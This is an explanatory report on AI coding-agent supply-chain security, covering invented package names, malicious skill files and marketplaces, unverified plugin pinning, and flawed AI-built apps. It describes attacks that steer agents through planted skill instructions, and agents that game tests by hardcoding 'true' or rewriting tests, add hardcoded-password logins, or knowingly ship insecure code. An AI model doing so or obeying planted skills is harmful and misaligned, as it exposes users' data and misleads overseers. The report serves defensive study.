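In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found the same problem in a small test of models that people can run locally. Their detector flagged 179 package recommendations as suspicious, half of them for packages that existed on PyPI. It caught these mainly by checking how many maintainers the package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page. Such a check can raise false alarms about small, honest projects, and an attacker can add a GitHub link, but it does examine something other than the name.

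### Preventing invented names

Another approach stops the model from writing an invalid name. PackMonitor, built by Liu and colleagues, starts with a list of permitted packages. When the model begins a Python install command, the system blocks any next fragment of text that could not lead to a name on the list, and it lets the model end the name only when the whole name matches one on the list. The rest of the answer is unaffected.

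In tests on five models, this method reduced invented packages in install commands to zero and added less than 0.6 seconds to the average response time. The guarantee covers only what the system monitors. Liu and colleagues did not test the method on coding agents or on files that list dependencies, which agents often edit directly. It also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so customers of a commercial model could use it only if the provider offered it.

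PackMonitor's protection also depends on who chooses the packages on its list. If the list copies all of PyPI, an attacker's package becomes permitted at the next update. A company can instead list only packages its own staff have examined. Spracklen and colleagues consider curated lists a blunt tool that needs constant updating, which is a fair objection for a team that tries new packages every week. A sports club's website needs few packages and could manage with a short list if somebody competent drew it up.

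Other methods reduce the number of invented names without eliminating them. Djire and colleagues gave small models a selection of real packages to consult, which lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1% but made JavaScript results worse for seven of the eight models. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model on correct answers and cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell by half.

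For coding agents, a check immediately before installation is more practical because it works with any model. Sharma and colleagues describe a check built by other researchers that refuses packages that are missing, misspelled, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. It stopped 10 of 11 simulated attacks, but it covers only install commands, so it misses packages that an agent writes into the manifest. A package's source matters as well as its name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that agents would install from untrusted registries almost whenever a project's instructions called for it. Checking the name, source and version before any code ran prevented most of these attacks.

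Registries can protect people who run no checks by refusing to let anyone register the names that models invent most often. Churilov's 104 shared names would be a sensible start, since they account for a large share of the mentions. Blocking them would make the attack less profitable and protect the club's treasurer, who never sees the name of the package his agent installs. It would not end the problem, because new models and new questions will produce other names.

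## Trusting marketplaces, skill files and plugins

A package name that a model invents once can reach many agents if somebody saves it in an instruction file that other people copy. Developers share such files, along with other add-ons for agents and editors, through marketplaces that look like app stores. Most of these marketplaces check submissions much less than Apple checks apps.

### What people install

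A skill file is a text file of instructions, including commands to run, that a coding agent follows. It might describe how to build a web page in a company's style or how to upgrade an old program. Akamai, a web security company, explains that an agent first loads only each skill's short description and reads the rest when a task seems to need it. People may therefore not notice when the agent uses a skill they installed months earlier.

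A tool connector lets an agent use an outside service, such as a calendar or a database. Most follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. An editor extension adds a feature to a code editor. A plugin bundles several add-ons, sometimes with hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and two makers of coding tools published a common format for plugins, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

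All of these are installed software. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins for Claude Code don't run in a sandbox and that every part of a plugin gets the user's full permissions. A skill can start a command, which runs a script, which contacts a connector, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

### Why a text file acts as software

A skill file looks like documentation, with headings and bullet points in plain English, but its reader is an agent that can run commands. Ordinary documentation has no effect until a person decides to act on it. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent treats a skill as having roughly the same authority as a request from the user. If the file contains a command to install a package, loading the skill can have the same result as running an installer.

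Unlike a conventional program, a skill works only if a model follows its instructions, but this is a weak defence against malicious ones. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* cites a test of 2,826 malicious skill files by Yang and colleagues, in which the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code.

Because skills are written in plain English, they should be easier to review than code. The sports club's treasurer can't judge a code change, but he could read a page of instructions and ask why a skill for writing newsletters needs his passwords. However, some harmful instructions look like ordinary advice. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless skills so that small, older models favoured a package the researchers had chosen. The scanners and AI auditors they tested had difficulty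 detecting the changes. A skill may also include scripts that the treasurer can't read, or send the agent to a web page that changes after he has checked it.

### Stars, downloads and other signals

Few people read a skill before installing it. They look at the listing instead.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the marketplace | The publisher met the rules for uploading | Whether anyone examined the contents |
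| GitHub stars | People bookmarked the repository | Whether they used or read this skill |
| Downloads | Computers fetched some version of it | Whether people chose it, and whether it has changed since |
| A clean scan | The scanner recognised nothing harmful | Whether it could recognise this kind of harm |
| A recommendation by the editor or agent | The name is on a list or fits the task | Who owns that name in the marketplace |

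Stars are easy to misread because they belong to a whole repository. One marketplace's page for *React Audit Grep Patterns*, a skill for checking old web code, shows 886 installs next to 41,400 stars, but the stars are for the collection that contains the skill. The install command on the same page includes an option that automatically answers "yes" to the confirmation question.

The security company AIR exploited this with a skill called brand-landingpage, aimed at non-technical users. It submitted the skill to a collection with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, whose maintainers accepted it within days. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and that, by AIR's own count, it reached roughly 26,000 agents. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. However, AIR sells protection against such attacks,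 and the skill collected only the user's email address, which left little harm for scanners to detect. The experiment is better evidence against trusting stars, because the skill gained the collection's stars just by being added to it.

Download counts have a different weakness, because they carry over when the contents change. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills, published the copies on skills.sh, a registry owned by Vercel, and later added code that steals passwords. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

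### The react-codeshift case

On 17 October 2025, a developer added 47 AI-written skill files to a public GitHub repository in a single change. At least two of them contained commands for updating web code with a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name blends those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to this change and saw no sign that anyone had reviewed the files. The mistake supports his conclusion, because anyone who tried the command would have seen it fail.

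By the time Eriksen registered the name, it had spread to 237 repositories. About 100 of these were forks, complete copies of a repository made through GitHub, with the file still in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone had translated it into Japanese, and someone else had rewritten the command for a different tool but kept the invented name. He found no major projects among the copies. The figure of 237 overstates how many people adopted the instruction, because anyone who forks a repository for one skill gets all the others too.

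On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm and published an empty package to stop an attacker from taking the name. npm counted about 74 downloads that day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following five days. He says mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package, which normally produces 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files.

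The 12 downloads in five days are good evidence that something was still requesting the package, but they don't show what it was. One developer repeating a failed task could have caused them all, and some could have come from automated tests or a late scanner. Agents are still the most likely explanation, because the name came from instructions written for agents. A person may also have approved the command, since it used npx, which asks for confirmation before downloading a new package.

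Whether an agent or a person ran the command would have made little difference to an attacker. npx downloads a package and runs it in one step, so npm's newer block on install scripts would not have stopped an attack. Nobody was harmed, but the case shows that a single invented name can keep producing requests without any model inventing it again.

The skill's later history also shows that a risk label can mean little. In February 2026, an auditor on skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) failed a copy of it and suspected that its 20,990 stars were fake, because that seemed too many for one developer's upgrade tool. The stars more likely belonged to the whole collection. By 7 March the original skill named real tools, but an audit by the security company Snyk on skills.sh still rated it a medium risk because its commands fetched code from the web and ran it. Tessl's *react-modernization*,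 a listing in another marketplace, shows a Snyk warning of the same type under the label "Low".

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills there and identified 341, or 12%, as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign.

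Most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or programs for summarising videos. Their instructions told the user to install another program first. On Macs, that program was Atomic macOS Stealer, the malware that Huntress had found behind the shared ChatGPT conversation two months earlier. A few skills worked differently, including two that contained working code with a malicious command hidden in the middle, where a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would miss it.

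ClawHub had checked very little. Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Users' assumptions are less certain. Digital Applied, a marketing company, writes that users expected somebody to have vetted the skills, and Koi argues that people naturally install a prerequisite when it appears in professional-looking instructions, but neither gives a survey of users. Some may have known that anyone could publish on ClawHub and taken the risk anyway. The attackers in the main campaign needed a person to carry out the installation, so victims could still refuse, but they had no useful information to help them decide.

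By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, a smaller share (8%) of a much larger marketplace. Other estimates were higher. VPNCentral puts the total at 1,184, all from 12 accounts, and Bitdefender found that 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. OpenClaw later began scanning skills with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on a file. It also began verifying publishers and rescanning skills daily, according to Digital Applied. In April, Tencent scanned over 50,000 ClawHub skills and still found known malware, along with attacks that were harder to detect.

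### Recommended extensions that did not exist

Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae are AI code editors built from Microsoft's VS Code. Microsoft's licence bars them from its extension marketplace, so they use Open VSX, run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. But the editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, and some of those had never been on Open VSX, so anyone could have published an extension there under one of the missing names.

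A developer who had the PostgreSQL database installed would see a recommendation for a PostgreSQL extension without searching for one. Microsoft had chosen the extension for its own marketplace, but the other companies had not checked who owned that name in theirs. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes how researchers at Koi registered six of the names and uploaded extensions that did nothing, had no icon and described themselves as placeholders. These received more than 1,000 installs, over 500 of them for the PostgreSQL extension.

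Koi takes the installs as a measure of how much developers trust their editors. Some could have been automated, like the first 74 downloads of react-codeshift, but the recommendation is a good explanation for the rest, since there is no other reason to install a placeholder. The developers relied on the editor without reading the description. The mistake came from an old list that nobody had compared with the new marketplace, not from names invented by an AI.

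Koi reported the problem in November 2025. Cursor had fixed it by 1 December. Google twice closed the report, saying it would not fix the problem, but later accepted the report. It removed 13 extensions on 26 December and marked the problem as fixed on 1 January. Windsurf never replied. The Eclipse Foundation checked the other names on the editors' lists, which protected users of all four products.

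### The flaw in pinned plugins

ClawHub had accepted skills without examining them, but some marketplaces for coding agents review a plugin and pin it to one snapshot of its code. The snapshot is identified by a string of characters called a commit hash. If the plugin's owner later changes the code, users should still receive the reviewed snapshot.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but never confirmed that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already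 on someone's computer.

Users reasonably assumed that someone had reviewed the code. Someone could have read and approved it, but one of the four conditions for human review was not met, because the reviewer had not seen the version that would run. A careful company that allowed only reviewed plugins was therefore exposed as well.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single check that compares the code received with the code requested. Anthropic and OpenAI had added this check by the time AIR published, but Microsoft had not. Google chose to retire Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent performs the installation.

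npm had a related problem with trusted publishing, a way of releasing packages without long-lived passwords that an attacker could steal. Braden (2026), in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*, describes how it works. The service that hosts the source code issues a temporary credential naming the repository, and the registry accepts a release only if this matches what the package's maintainer has configured. This certifies where a release came from, but not that the code is safe. On npm it sometimes failed to certify even the origin. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that trusted a repository's name instead of its permanent identifier. Anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish to them, as Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports. GitHub shipped a fix on 2 October, and configurations that nobody uses within 48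 hours now expire, according to Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*.

### Is trust in marketplaces mostly sound?

One reply is that people have no choice but to trust marketplaces, and that doing so usually works. The first claim is plainly right. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) cites Bloom's estimate that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, not counting their dependencies. Spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 12 hours a month, and most packages take longer than that to read.

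There is also evidence that other people's checks work. On 28 July 2026, an AI system run by Wordfence (2026), which protects WordPress sites, found a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 active installations less than two hours after somebody added it. Koi and Eriksen claimed their names before an attacker did. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed only 157 as malicious, about one in 640.

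That rate is low but still high enough to justify reading. In the earlier example, ten minutes spent reading a package saved £5 on average. Under the same assumptions, but with one malicious skill in 640, reading saves about £78, and at ClawHub's rate in early February it would have saved almost £6,000. A skill is also usually shorter than a package and written in plain language. The exact sums mean little, because the assumed cost of an infection is only an illustration and people don't choose skills at random. Still, a person who sensibly skips reading an established package can have good reason to read a new skill.

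Other people can catch malicious code, as happened with the xz backdoor, but only if somebody examines it. Companies are paid to monitor WordPress plugins, but ClawHub had grown to thousands of skills before anyone audited the whole collection.

### What a marketplace would have to check

To deserve its users' trust, a marketplace would first have to know who controls each item and notice when that changes. A name alone doesn't show this. AIR reports taking over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents.

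A review would have to examine what a skill makes the agent do as well as the code that comes with it. HackerNoobTips reports that 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in one study of malicious skills were in the instruction file, which a scanner built for code may ignore. For react-codeshift, looking up the package name would have been enough. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* argues that inspecting files can never be enough, because a skill can also direct the agent to websites and tools. Ory sells runtime controls for agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Apple's reviewers face the same limit with apps whose behaviour can be changed from a server.

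Each update needs the same examination as the original, or attackers can publish something harmless and change it later. The agent then has to confirm that it received the files that were examined. The skill *Agent Supply Chain Integrity* does this by recording a fingerprint of every file in a plugin and later checking the files against those fingerprints. The marketplace also needs a way to reach people who have already installed a skill or plugin. When Vercel and Microsoft removed the password-stealing skills Zenity had found, users still had to delete their own copies, according to TechRadar.

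Koi believes that people can't review a marketplace by hand once it has 2,000 skills. At ten minutes each, one person could read 2,857 skills in about 12 weeks, which is manageable. Keeping up would have been much harder, because ClawHub added nearly 8,000 skills in the next two weeks or so. Reviewing those as they arrived would have taken about 16 people working full time, before counting updates. A large company could afford that many reviewers, but a volunteer project probably couldn't.

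A smaller marketplace could let anyone publish but recommend only the few hundred skills its reviewers had read, and label those clearly. It could also show how many installs a skill has without the stars given to the collection it belongs to. The club's treasurer could then choose from the reviewed list, and developers who wanted something newer would know they had to read it themselves.

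## Apps published without anyone reading the code

The club's website can still let strangers read the members' invoices even if every package and skill the treasurer's agent uses is free of malicious code. The agent also wrote some of the site's code, and nobody has read that either. An attacker can exploit a mistake in such a site without having to plant malicious code.

### From a prompt to a public address

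A treasurer opens an app builder such as Lovable and asks for an area where members can log in and download their invoices. He logs in to the preview as a test member, downloads an invoice, and then presses the button that publishes the site at a public address.

A website like this has a front end, which runs in the visitor's browser and draws the pages, and a back end, which runs on servers and holds the data. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable apps do most of their work in the front end and leave logins and storage to outside services. Supabase, one such service, provides a ready-made database that browsers can query directly. When a member opens the invoice page, her browser asks the database for her invoices and sends along a key that identifies the project. Every visitor's browser receives this key, so anyone can copy it and send other requests.

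The database therefore needs access rules that set which rows of a table each person may read or change. Supabase calls this row-level security. Without it, the database fulfills any request that carries the public key. The treasurer's preview looks right because the page requests only the test member's invoices, but a stranger can request everyone's.

Other keys have to stay secret, such as one that lets the club send email through a paid service. If the agent puts that key in the front end, the emails still go out, but any visitor can find the key and send mail at the club's expense.

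The agent may also put a check only in the browser. For example, the page may hide the "delete member" button from ordinary members while the server accepts the request from anyone. Visitors can skip these checks because they control their own browsers. Michels and colleagues describe the case of Enrichlead, a paid service whose non-technical founder had advertised that it contained "zero hand written code". Its keys were exposed and people could bypass its paywall, so outsiders overran it within 48 hours in March 2025, and the founder shut it down soon afterwards.

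To find these flaws, the treasurer would have to act like a stranger or a dishonest member.

Professionals can also publish more than they intend. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code on npm with a debugging file that contained about 512,000 lines of the product's private source code. The packaging settings had not excluded the file. Xie (2026) points out in *VibeGuard* that people tell an AI what to build but seldom what to leave out. Claude Code's lead developer had said that the tool wrote all his contributions, but that does not establish whether he read them. Running the program would not have revealed the extra file.

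### The missing access rules in Lovable apps

Palmer discovered on 20 March 2025 that apps built with Lovable often lacked proper access rules. The first one found was Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Anyone could retrieve its users' data by altering a request, according to Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*. Palmer's follow-up scan found 303 endpoints without proper rules, across 170 projects. The problem, as described in Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), includes rules that existed but didn't match what the app was supposed to allow. Outsiders could also add false data to some projects.

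The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 30 May 2025. Spain's national cybersecurity institute rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* lists it as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

That may accurately describe the contract, but it does little for safety. The treasurer can't write rules he has never heard of, and he can't tell from a working preview that they are missing.

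App builders have improved their default settings since then, according to Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*. In its scans of AI-built projects, the company still finds wrong or incomplete access rules more often than any other flaw, partly because developers override the defaults.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular early in 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, SecurityBrief UK reports. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company found a Supabase key in the site's front end and no rules limiting what the key could access. With proper rules, the key would have been harmless because it then "acts like a project identifier", as Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote in the company's blog post, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*.

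Wiz tested this by sending a request straight to the database, which returned secret tokens belonging to the site's best-known agents. Neowin explains that with rules in place, the researchers would have received an error or an empty list. Wiz then mapped the whole database and found about 4.75 million exposed records. These included 1.5 million agents' tokens, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services. Outsiders could also write to the database, so an attacker could have changed posts that other people's agents would later read. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

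Schlicht's remark is about who wrote the code, and he may have read some of it. To find the problem by reading the code, he would have had to know what to look for, because the problem was something missing. But one request sent without logging in was enough to reveal it, and the same test would have exposed flaws in many of the Lovable apps.

### An audit of 200 published apps

Two well-known incidents can't show how common such flaws are. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure this.

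Apps don't come labelled as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave behind, such as a settings folder or a line naming Lovable as the author. They found 74,800 repositories, and 38,078 remained after they removed tutorials, poorly documented projects and very small or very large ones. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines, judging by the signatures agents attach to their work. That left 9,041 projects, nearly all of them web apps. They found 984 web apps running at a public address and picked 200 at random.

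These criteria show that an AI wrote nearly all the code, but not whether anyone read it. Deng and colleagues infer from the speed of the work that careful review was unlikely. The median project had 8,254 lines and took just over eight days from first change to last. At SmartBear's recommended review speed, a person could read that much code in about 27 hours, so some owners may have read theirs. Most owners probably didn't, but the study covers AI-written apps whether or not anyone read their code.

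To find flaws, the researchers ran four automated audits on each app, pairing each of two coding agents with each of two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and keeping only flaws confirmed to have been introduced by an AI reduced these to 2,125. Another agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each flaw by trying a harmless version of the attack on the live site, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined the code and the site for every remaining case, and counted a flaw only if both considered it exploitable.

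The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws. Without the checks on exploitability, the total would have been almost 80% higher. The process doesn't seem to have missed many real flaws, since two outside specialists independently audited 20 of the apps and found nothing new.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and those apps had a median of six flaws each. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high. The table shows the five most common kinds.

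| Kind of flaw | What it could mean for the club | Share of all flaws | Share of apps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | A member opens other members' invoices | 28.6% | 64% |
| Injection | Text typed into a form runs as a command | 16.8% | 54% |
| Authentication failure | Someone logs in without the right password | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failure | The site stores secrets in an easily readable form | 9.4% | 36.5% |
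| Security misconfiguration | The server runs with unsafe settings | 9.1% | 36.5% |

One flaw in a platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information, and another gave an attacker full control of the server.

The 91% figure counts an app with one minor flaw the same as an app that publishes its entire database, and many of these open-source projects may hold little worth stealing. Michels and colleagues cite a scan by the security company RedAccess that found about 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit and similar services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. So most AI-built apps probably have a flaw, but far fewer expose something valuable.

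### What a reader could have caught

Deng and colleagues also traced how each flaw arose. In 55.5% of cases, the agent broke a security rule that the user never stated, such as checking outside text before putting it on a page. A reader has to know the rule to notice such a flaw. In another 14.7%, the agent built something insecure because it was good enough for a demonstration. One app "encrypted" its users' login tokens with an encoding that anyone can reverse, which was labeled in the code as being for a demo.

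Other flaws would have been obvious to anyone who read the code. One login page accepted any password for an existing account. Its code contained a comment to add the password check later and "just log them in" for now. Another agent worked around an error with the login service by adding a second login route with a fixed password in the code. A third added a check to a new part of an app but left 11 older functions without it.

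A competent programmer would probably have caught the first two immediately. The unprotected older functions are harder to catch, because a reviewer who reads only the diff sees a sensible new check but not the places that lack it. The treasurer never opened the file, but he might have understood the comment about passwords if he had.

### Code that works and code that is secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, to measure how agents handle tasks with a known security risk. An audit of finished apps can't show this. The benchmark began with 200 feature requests from real open-source Python projects, and the version published in 2026 has 186. In every case, a human programmer had written the feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature's code and, without mentioning the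 flaw, asked an agent to write it again. They then ran the project's ordinary tests, which show whether the feature works, and separate tests for the flaw.

The best agent at the time, which used Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 11.8%. Almost four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working, secure code to only 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked.

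Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, now runs newer models on the benchmark. It tells agents to follow good security practice, excludes some tasks with unreasonably strict tests and discounts fixes that a model copied or remembered from training. The table combines Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with September 2026 results from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

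| Agent and model | Tested | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Security has improved quickly, but more than half of the working solutions are still insecure. Ordinary tests miss such flaws because the feature works correctly for its intended user. For example, Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, once made its error log available at an address that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could open it, not just the owner. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the Fable 5.1 agent solved this task by reading how the program handled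 such addresses, noticing that they bypassed the check and building the page differently.

Haynes compares merging an agent's code because it passes its tests to "flipping a coin". The comparison is fair for the benchmark's tasks, which all come from places where somebody had already made a security mistake. Many changes in ordinary work carry no such risk, so the share of insecure code there should be lower.

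The benchmark doesn't show that agents are worse than people either. The original programmers would have scored zero, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that people had got wrong. Other programmers might have done better, but nobody gave them the same tasks.

### Is AI-written code worse, or only less often read?

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, then have inspectors search both sets of code equally hard without knowing who wrote which. It would also include both reviewed and unreviewed code from each, because a colleague has often reviewed a professional's code, while nobody has reviewed the treasurer's. None of the studies in this section includes all four groups.

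Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of vibe-coded apps and cite OWASP's figure of 3.74% for applications in general. They warn against comparing the two directly because the datasets differ in scope and in how thoroughly people searched for flaws, and OWASP's data doesn't separate human code from AI code.

Michels and colleagues report an analysis of 470 open-source pull requests from December 2025 by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Pull requests written with AI had an average of 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the others, and 1.57 times as many security issues. CodeRabbit inferred authorship from notes that agents add to their changes, so its "human" group probably includes some unlabelled AI code, which would make the true gap larger. If the AI pull requests were longer, that alone would give them more issues. Early experiments by Perry's and Sandoval's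 teams also disagreed about the size of the difference.

So AI code probably had somewhat more security flaws per change in 2025, though models have improved since. How much this matters compared with the loss of review depends on how many flaws reviewers catch. Suppose that CodeRabbit's ratio is right, that unreviewed human code has 100 flaws for a given amount of work, and that a reviewer finds half the flaws in any code.

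| | Nobody reviews it | A person reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human code** | 100 flaws | 50 flaws |
| **AI code** | 157 flaws | about 79 flaws |

Replacing reviewed human code with unreviewed AI code then triples the number of flaws, and more of the increase comes from the missing review than from the change of author. Reviewed AI code would also be safer than unreviewed human code. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the flaws, the change of author matters more. The evidence here doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth, because no study has counted the flaws in the same AI-written code with and without human review.

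Deng and colleagues ran the nearest test, an experiment that changed the instructions or the model instead of adding a reviewer. They took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short request from a non-expert, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding "review your changes" lowered this only to 23.8%, a difference of four runs in 210. Asking for code that was "ready for production" lowered it to 11.0%, and adding a skill file of security instructions lowered it to 11.9%. A stronger model did no better than the standard one.

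The flaw returned more often when the technical instructions were more detailed, in 45.7% of runs. The researchers think the agent followed the instructions too literally and had less room for its own judgement about security. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had noted the risk in its working and delivered the insecure code anyway. An agent's brief check of its own work is therefore a poor substitute for review, although a separate AI reviewer may do better.

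The comparison with a professional may not matter much to the treasurer. If the club could never have paid for one, the alternative to an AI-built members' area is probably a spreadsheet attached to an email. An emailed spreadsheet has security problems too, but strangers can't query it over the internet.

### When there is too much to read

Professional teams that want to review everything face a different problem, because agents write code faster than people read it. Michels and colleagues cite data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams' work. By May 2026 the developers were completing 33.7% more tasks, but review time had risen by 441%. Bugs per developer were up 54%, and incidents per pull request had more than tripled.

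Michels and colleagues class this as vendor data of medium reliability. The review figure may include time that changes spend waiting for a reviewer, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more carefully. Incidents rose along with review time, which suggests that reviewers aren't reading more carefully or that the code has become harder to check.

The volume of code can end review without anyone deciding to end it. For example, five developers who each spend an hour a day reviewing code, at 300 lines an hour, can read 1,500 lines a day. If their AI agents write 3,000 lines a day, the team will have 30,000 unread lines after 20 working days, or 100 hours of reading. The team can slow the agents down, spend more time on review, read faster or approve some changes unread. The last two are the easiest, and the log still shows an approval for every change. In a survey by CloudBees,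 a software company, 93% of organisations said they had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56% said they always enforced it.

Better models don't remove the problem. Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1's run on the benchmark cost $672 and produced 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure. Nobody could tell which 67 were secure without checking all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, checking them would cost about $7,800, more than eleven times as much as producing them. As agents get cheaper, review makes up more of the total cost, and skipping it becomes more tempting.

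A large company can still review a great deal of code. Stripe, which processes online payments, merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. At half an hour each, reading them would take about 16 full-time people, out of some 10,000 employees. Small volunteer projects don't have that many people to spare. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty program after six years because worthless AI-written reports were overwhelming the maintainers. Apple's reviewers have also faced a flood of submissions, though Apple could hire more reviewers.

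After two serious outages in March 2026, Amazon introduced a 90-day rule requiring two people to review every change to about 335 critical systems. An internal document had linked a series of incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes", although Amazon publicly blamed misconfigured access controls.

The sports club could do the same on a smaller scale. A hired programmer would need more than three working days to read the median app in Deng's study, and the club may not want to pay for that. In an hour or two, she could log in as one member and try to open another's invoices, query the database without logging in, and search the front end for secret keys. She would miss many injection flaws but catch the kind of mistake that exposed Moltbook.

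## Using AI to review what AI does

A sports club can hire a programmer for an hour or two to review its code, but a company whose AI agents write thousands of lines a day would soon need more reviewers than it could hire. Some engineering teams have concluded that people should stop trying to review all of it, and want a machine to check each step instead. A few want nobody to read the code at all.

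### The case for taking people out

Anthropic makes the milder version of the argument. It argues that people approve nearly every permission prompt and many turn the prompts off, whereas an automated check isn't affected by fatigue and protects users who would otherwise have no check. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 launch announcement, presents automatic review as a "middle path" between approving everything and skipping all checks. Automatic review also lets an agent work for hours without waiting for anyone. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive developers may have been the first to switch it on.

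StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can use a company's systems, goes much further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its co-founder McCarthy (2026) bars people from both writing and reviewing code. He adds that engineers who do something by hand should ask why a model isn't doing it. His reason is that in late 2024 models became good enough for long projects to "compound correctness rather than error", whereas before that, small mistakes accumulated until the program failed. People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do and which constraints matter, and agents do everything after that.

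The three-person team soon found that ordinary tests couldn't replace a person reading the code. Agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true", and they could rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the project's code. An AI model judges each simulated attempt, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of attempts that would probably have satisfied the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working copies of Slack, Google Docs and other services that its product connects to.

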